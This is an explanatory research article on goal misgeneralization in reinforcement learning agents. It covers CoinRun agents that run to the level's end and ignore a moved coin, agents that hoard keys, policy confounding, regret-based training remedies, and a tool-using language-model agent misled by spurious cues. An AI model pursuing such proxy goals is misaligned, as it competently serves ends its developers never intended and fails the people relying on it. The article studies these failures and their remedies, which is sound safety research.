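Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent acts competently in a new setting but pursues a goal other than the one that training rewarded. It differs from a failure of skill, such as hitting a saw that the agent would have cleared on a training level. Value learning might contribute to goal misgeneralization because the value loss trains a shared encoder to represent whatever predicts return, including things the designer never meant the agent to pursue. But the best-known example comes from agents that trained on 100,000 levels, where memorization should be weak.

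### Telling a wrong goal from a lack of skill

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations and a formal definition. They ask which of two models better explains an agent's path $\tau$ through the new environment. One is a mixture of agents that each pursue some reward function $R$. The other is a mixture of devices $d$, which are fixed rules for choosing actions without a goal:

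$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_R p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_d p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d).$$

The weights $\eta$ are prior probabilities. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its paths are on average more probable under the agent model and its reward is low.

They checked this definition on scripted paths in a 20 × 20 grid. The table gives the negative log-likelihood of each kind of path, where a lower number means a better explanation.

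| Path | Agent model | Device model |
|---|---|---|
| To the goal, in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 |
| To the goal's old position, after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 |
| Mostly random moves from an unfamiliar start | 72 | 69 |
| To the goal, wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 |

Only the random path looks more like a device than an agent. A path to the goal's old position looks as purposeful as a path to the goal itself, so we need the reward to distinguish them. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that *low* reward has no formal definition here. The calculation also becomes intractable in larger environments, so in Procgen, Langosco and colleagues inferred goals by moving objects and watching where the agents went.

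The generalization gap can't detect this kind of failure. CoinRun's ordinary test levels have the coin at the right-hand end, as the training levels do. In Raileanu and Fergus's experiments, PPO scored 8.6 out of 10 on those test levels, DAAC 9.2 and IDAAC 9.4. An agent that ran to the right and ignored the coin could have earned the same scores.

### What happened when the coin moved

Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents on CoinRun for 200 million steps, with the coin at the end of every level. The actor and critic shared an encoder. The researchers then put the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin.

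Success rates alone understate the problem, because the coin often lies on the agent's route. In a repeat of the experiment for *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected 59.13 per cent of the moved coins and a baseline agent collected 55.50 per cent. The difference may reflect only the standard agent's greater skill at avoiding monsters and lava. Langosco and colleagues compared how often their agents missed the coin with how often an agent would miss an invisible one. Their agents missed it slightly less often, so they may have had a weak preference for it.

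When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) replicated the original failure and found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20 per cent of a level learned to collect them wherever they appeared.

Three other tasks produced similar failures:

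- **Cheese in a maze:** the cheese was always in the top right corner during training. When it moved, the agent still went to the corner. Letting the cheese vary within a region around the corner helped, but agents kept relying on its location until the region was quite large.
- **A yellow line:** the agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time in 102 trials.
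- **Keys and chests:** the agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys. On levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent collected all the keys before opening the last chest. It sometimes spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys pictured in its own inventory.

The choice of the yellow gem depended partly on chance. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. The agents detected the goal through one arbitrary colour channel of the image, and retraining with a different random seed could change the preference. Comparing one agent trained with value gradients to one trained without them would therefore reveal very little.

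### The actor and critic learned different things

Langosco and colleagues also tested what the two parts of the CoinRun agent responded to. They compared the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a coin. The predicted value was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, but the coin made no discernible difference. (Not every CoinRun critic ignores coins, which usually raised the predicted value in Hilton and colleagues' main agent.)

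Langosco and colleagues then let the agent pass through the wall at the end of the level. The critic's prediction peaked just before the wall, where the coin lies in training. But in all 114 episodes in which the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right and went through. They conclude that the critic had learned to value the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

This result rules out the simplest link, in which the policy takes its goal directly from the critic, because such a policy would have stayed at the wall. The shared encoder could still have influenced the policy, because two output heads can use the same features in different ways. The disagreement between actor and critic is less surprising given that the actor does not use the critic's output during play and neither had trained on states beyond the wall.

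### How value learning could favour the wrong goal

A feature can predict return without causing the reward. In the keys and chests environment, keys are scarce during training, so each one normally leads to another opened chest, and an accurate critic learns that collecting a key raises the expected return. Tracking whether enough chests remain would improve its predictions little. The correct value target therefore already reflects the proxy, collecting keys, and a shared encoder passes the relevant features to the policy.

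In CoinRun, the corresponding feature is progress through the level. Suppose the expected return rises evenly from 3 at the start of a level to 10 at the end, because the agent often dies on the way. A critic that doesn't encode progress then has a mean squared error of at least 4.1. Once the agent nearly always succeeds and the value rises only from 9.5 to 10, that minimum falls to 0.02. These numbers are illustrative, but encoding progress probably reduces the critic's error most early in training, when the policy's gradient is least informative.

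A feature that the encoder learns early could then affect which goal the policy learns. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to represent than the intended goal, or that provide more frequent feedback. If the encoder already represents progress through the level, a policy can succeed without learning to recognize coins.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides some evidence that early goals persist. Brown and Young used PPO to train agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Many agents then trained on a second object for another 3 million steps. To measure preferences, they put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, for all 276 pairs of 24 objects. The choices were fairly consistent. After fitting one score per object,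 they could predict an agent's more frequent choice in 90 per cent of held-out pairs.

In Brown and Young's experiments, agents kept their preferences from the first stage of training through the second, even for features that the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, agents valued it more strongly and learned less about the new feature. The argument about early progress features depends on effects like these. However, Brown and Young changed the goal during training, whereas CoinRun's goal stays the same. They also did not vary how the agents learned value.

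### Why memorization is an unlikely cause

The cue that misleads the CoinRun agent is common to all training levels. The coin is always at the end, so its placement doesn't identify the level. An encoder with no information about which level the agent is in could still support a policy that always runs to the right.

The amount of training data is also evidence against memorization. Langosco and colleagues' agents trained for an average of 2,000 steps on each level, compared with 125,000 in the usual 200-level setup. Adding levels of the same kind makes memorization harder but leaves the two goals indistinguishable. The change that helped was moving the coin in 2 per cent of levels, which distinguishes the goals but hardly affects how easy the levels are to memorize. Brown and Young's agents saw a new maze in every episode, so memorizing mazes can't explain their preferences either.

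Heavy memorization may prevent goal misgeneralization. Langosco and colleagues list diverse training as a prerequisite for it, because an agent that has only memorized sequences of actions lacks the skill to pursue any goal in a new level. It would die or get stuck before its goal became clear.

Goal misgeneralization also occurs without a critic. Shah and colleagues describe a language model, trained without a value network, that learned to evaluate linear expressions from examples in its prompt. In those examples, the model had to ask for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had no unknowns, it still asked an unnecessary question.

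These arguments are stronger against memorization than against value learning in general. Keys, walls and progress predict return in every training level, so a value loss could favour them without making the encoder more specific to a level. But some evidence suggests that value learning isn't needed to explain the outcome. Brown and Young built a simple model of how preferences develop, in which a few numbers change to increase expected reward. The model predicted the agents' preferences well even though it has no value function.

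### Habits can make a cue predictive

An agent's own behaviour can create misleading cues that hold on every level. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their mazes, the agent sees a green or purple signal at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. An agent with memory can remember the signal. But if it always takes the upper path after a green signal and the lower path after a purple one, it can soon infer the correct goal from its position and forget the signal.

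Suau and colleagues then added ice that pushed the agent from one path to the other. PPO agents could no longer choose the correct goal, although these positions were all possible in the original maze. Formally, a policy $\pi$ confounds the features $\Phi(s)$ if

$$R^\pi\bigl(\Phi(s),a\bigr) \neq R^\pi\bigl(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a\bigr)$$

for some state and action, or if the same kind of difference arises for the next state's features. The left side is the reward when the agent arrives by its usual behaviour. The right side is the reward when someone sets the features directly, so that the agent may have come from anywhere. In the maze, reaching the green goal normally means that the signal was green, but an agent placed there could have seen either colour.

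Policy confounding is a more plausible link between value learning and wrong goals than memorization is. Once the agent has settled into a habit, a critic can predict its return from position alone, without the signal. Similarly, an agent that always plays a level at the same speed can infer its position from a timer. Suau and colleagues cite the agents that Song and colleagues trained on Sonic as an example.

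In their experiments, however, the variety of the data mattered more than whether the agent learned values. PPO's score in the altered mazes rose at first, then fell as the agent settled on one route. Deep Q-learning, which chooses actions entirely from bootstrapped value estimates, kept playing the altered mazes perfectly when it stored 100,000 past steps, but when it stored only 10,000, its score in the icy maze fell too. Taking random actions on 20 per cent of steps also prevented PPO's decline in the icy maze, but not in a task where the agent had to collect a key and then open a door.

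A critic can even help an agent avoid bad habits, as the key and door task in *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) shows. The observation includes whether the agent has the key, but a policy could ignore this and move right whenever the agent is next to the door. The table compares two ways of scoring that move, with the advantage measured against the average value at that position.

| How often the agent takes the best action | Visits with the key | Return for moving right, with / without key | Advantage of moving right, with / without key |
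|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83.2% | 1 / 0 | 0.305 / −0.695 |
| 70% | 98.2% | 1 / 0 | 0.040 / −0.960 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 1 / 0 | 0.006 / −0.994 |

If the agent trains on returns, every success reinforces moving right, and successes are far more common than failures. If it trains on advantages, routine successes have almost no effect, but rare failures have a large one. Suau proves that the advantage contains the factor $1 - P^\pi(s,a \mid \Phi(s))$, which is small for common combinations of state and action. PPO agents trained on advantages did well in altered versions of all three test environments, while agents trained on returns did poorly.

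Many PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which makes the small advantages of routine successes large again. Agents trained this way failed in the altered version of the key and door task, and Suau suggests that this explains PPO's earlier failures. He tested only small grid worlds, and the proof requires returns that come at least partly from actual play. Advantages also can't solve the CoinRun problem, because when every training level has the coin at the end, running to the end always earns the reward and the agent has no failures to learn from.

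### Finding the levels that distinguish the goals

The most successful recent remedy changes which levels the agent trains on. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level distinguishing if an agent can pursue the proxy perfectly there but do badly on the true goal. Their method looks for levels $\theta$ where the policy has high regret, meaning that it earns much less than the best possible policy:

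$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta).$$

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and 1 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. A policy that fails all of them loses at most 0.01 on average, so ordinary training may stop improving before it corrects the mistake. If an adversary chooses the levels instead, it can select distinguishing levels every time, and the same policy's regret on those may be close to 1. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum also scores within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on any mixture of the available levels. This bound holds when the policy can observe which level it is in, and a weaker version holds when it can't.

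They tested this idea in three grid worlds: a maze where the cheese was usually in the corner, one where it was usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training produced the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the intended one. In the dish task, about 1 per cent was enough to prevent this.

The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on them more often. In the corner task, all of these methods learned the right goal when 1 per cent of levels were distinguishing. The best version also edited stored levels and used the highest possible return for each one. It succeeded in every task even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

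Without that knowledge, the method had to use the highest return the agent had ever achieved on a level as its estimate of the best possible return. This worked badly in keys and chests, because an agent that never opens all the chests can't discover how much reward it is missing. The version that edited levels then did worse than ordinary training. The method also needs distinguishing levels, either in the training set or created by the adversary's edits, and the reward must be correct in these rare levels.

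All the methods used PPO and the same network design, including the critic, so changing the levels was enough to change the goal the agent learned. Value learning may still contribute to goal misgeneralization, but this result shows that value gradients need not prevent an agent from learning the right goal once the training levels reveal it.

### What the remedies for memorization should do in CoinRun

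No published study appears to have tested separate encoders, a time-order loss or post-training distillation on levels with a moved coin. If the coin stays at the end of the level throughout training, all three leave the two goals ambiguous, but they could still affect which one a network learns.

Separate encoders would keep the critic's progress features away from the actor. They could also remove a reason to recognize coins, since a visible coin helps a critic predict that reward is close, while a policy can learn to run right without recognizing coins or walls. Separating the encoders could therefore reduce goal misgeneralization or make it worse, and DAAC's higher score on ordinary CoinRun levels doesn't show which. A more skilful agent with the wrong goal reaches the wrong place more often, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) warns that methods which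 usually improve generalization may be useless or harmful against goal misgeneralization.

A time-order loss would discourage features that track the agent's progress. But in training, coins also appear only near the end, so a frame with a coin almost certainly comes later than one without. The loss would therefore penalize coin features as well as wall features. It also would not stop the policy from running right at every step.

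Distillation gives the student a fresh encoder, but the training data contain no signal that favours the intended goal. Suppose the teacher moves right with probability 0.95 at the end of every level. A student can match this perfectly by responding to the coin, the wall or neither. Adding images of moved coins would strengthen the wrong behaviour if the teacher ignores them, because the student would then learn to run past coins.

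*Investigating the Robustness of Subtask Distillation under Spurious Correlation* (2026) examines a related problem in image classifiers, comparing methods for transferring part of a teacher model's ability to a student. When the training images contained an artificial spurious correlation, students trained by simple distillation did little better than chance on test images. A method that aligned the student's strategy more closely with the teacher's did much better. Such a method would help in CoinRun only if the teacher already pursued the coin.

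### Language models and critics

Value gradients can influence a language model's goals in the way proposed here only if its training includes a critic that shares layers with the policy. Some reinforcement learning methods for language models have no critic. Group relative policy optimization, for example, samples several answers to a prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average instead. PPO does use a critic, but developers can keep it separate from the policy.

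Misleading cues can cause goal misgeneralization even without value-target memorization. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) trained agents to answer factual questions by searching the web and mathematical ones by running Python code. Irrelevant text accompanied the factual questions. Adding this text to a mathematical question made the agent search the web, even though the task required code. The text was a reliable cue throughout training, like the end of a level in CoinRun. Policy-gradient training could produce this association without a critic.

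### An experiment that would settle the question

The test needs to change what the encoder learns about value without changing the levels that train the policy. Four groups of CoinRun agents would do this, all with the coin at the end of every level on which the policy trains:

1. Ordinary PPO with a shared encoder.
2. The same network, but with the value gradient blocked before it reaches the encoder.
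3. Ordinary PPO with an additional value head. This head learns fixed returns that a coin-seeking agent collected on levels with moved coins.
4. As in the third group, with the same images, but the additional head predicts the player's horizontal position instead of the return.

The last two groups see equally varied images, so a difference between them would come from the prediction target. Training a second set of ordinary PPO agents on 200 levels instead of 100,000 would test the effect of memorization. All comparisons should use agents that are equally good at reaching the end of new levels.

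Researchers could test whether each agent pursues the coin by running it twice on the same test level, once with the coin visible and once with it invisible. If the agent collects the coin only when it is visible, that is evidence of coin-seeking. Researchers could remove most accidental collisions from this measure by subtracting the coins the agent collects only when they are invisible and averaging over many levels. The table shows how the measure would change under each explanation alone.

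| Comparison | Memorization of levels | Value features in the encoder | Ambiguous levels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 training levels instead of 200 | increase | no change | no change |
| Value gradient blocked | increase, if value learning causes the memorization | increase | no change |
| Moved-coin returns instead of position | no change | increase | no change |

Each group needs many seeds because chance can determine which cue an agent learns. If 10 per cent of agents in one group and 40 per cent in another pursued the coin, about 32 seeds per group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level. Langosco and colleagues' runs took about 30 hours each on one graphics card, so each group would need about 960 hours on one card. The simplified maze from the colour and shape study ran 60 times faster, so it would be a good place to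 start.
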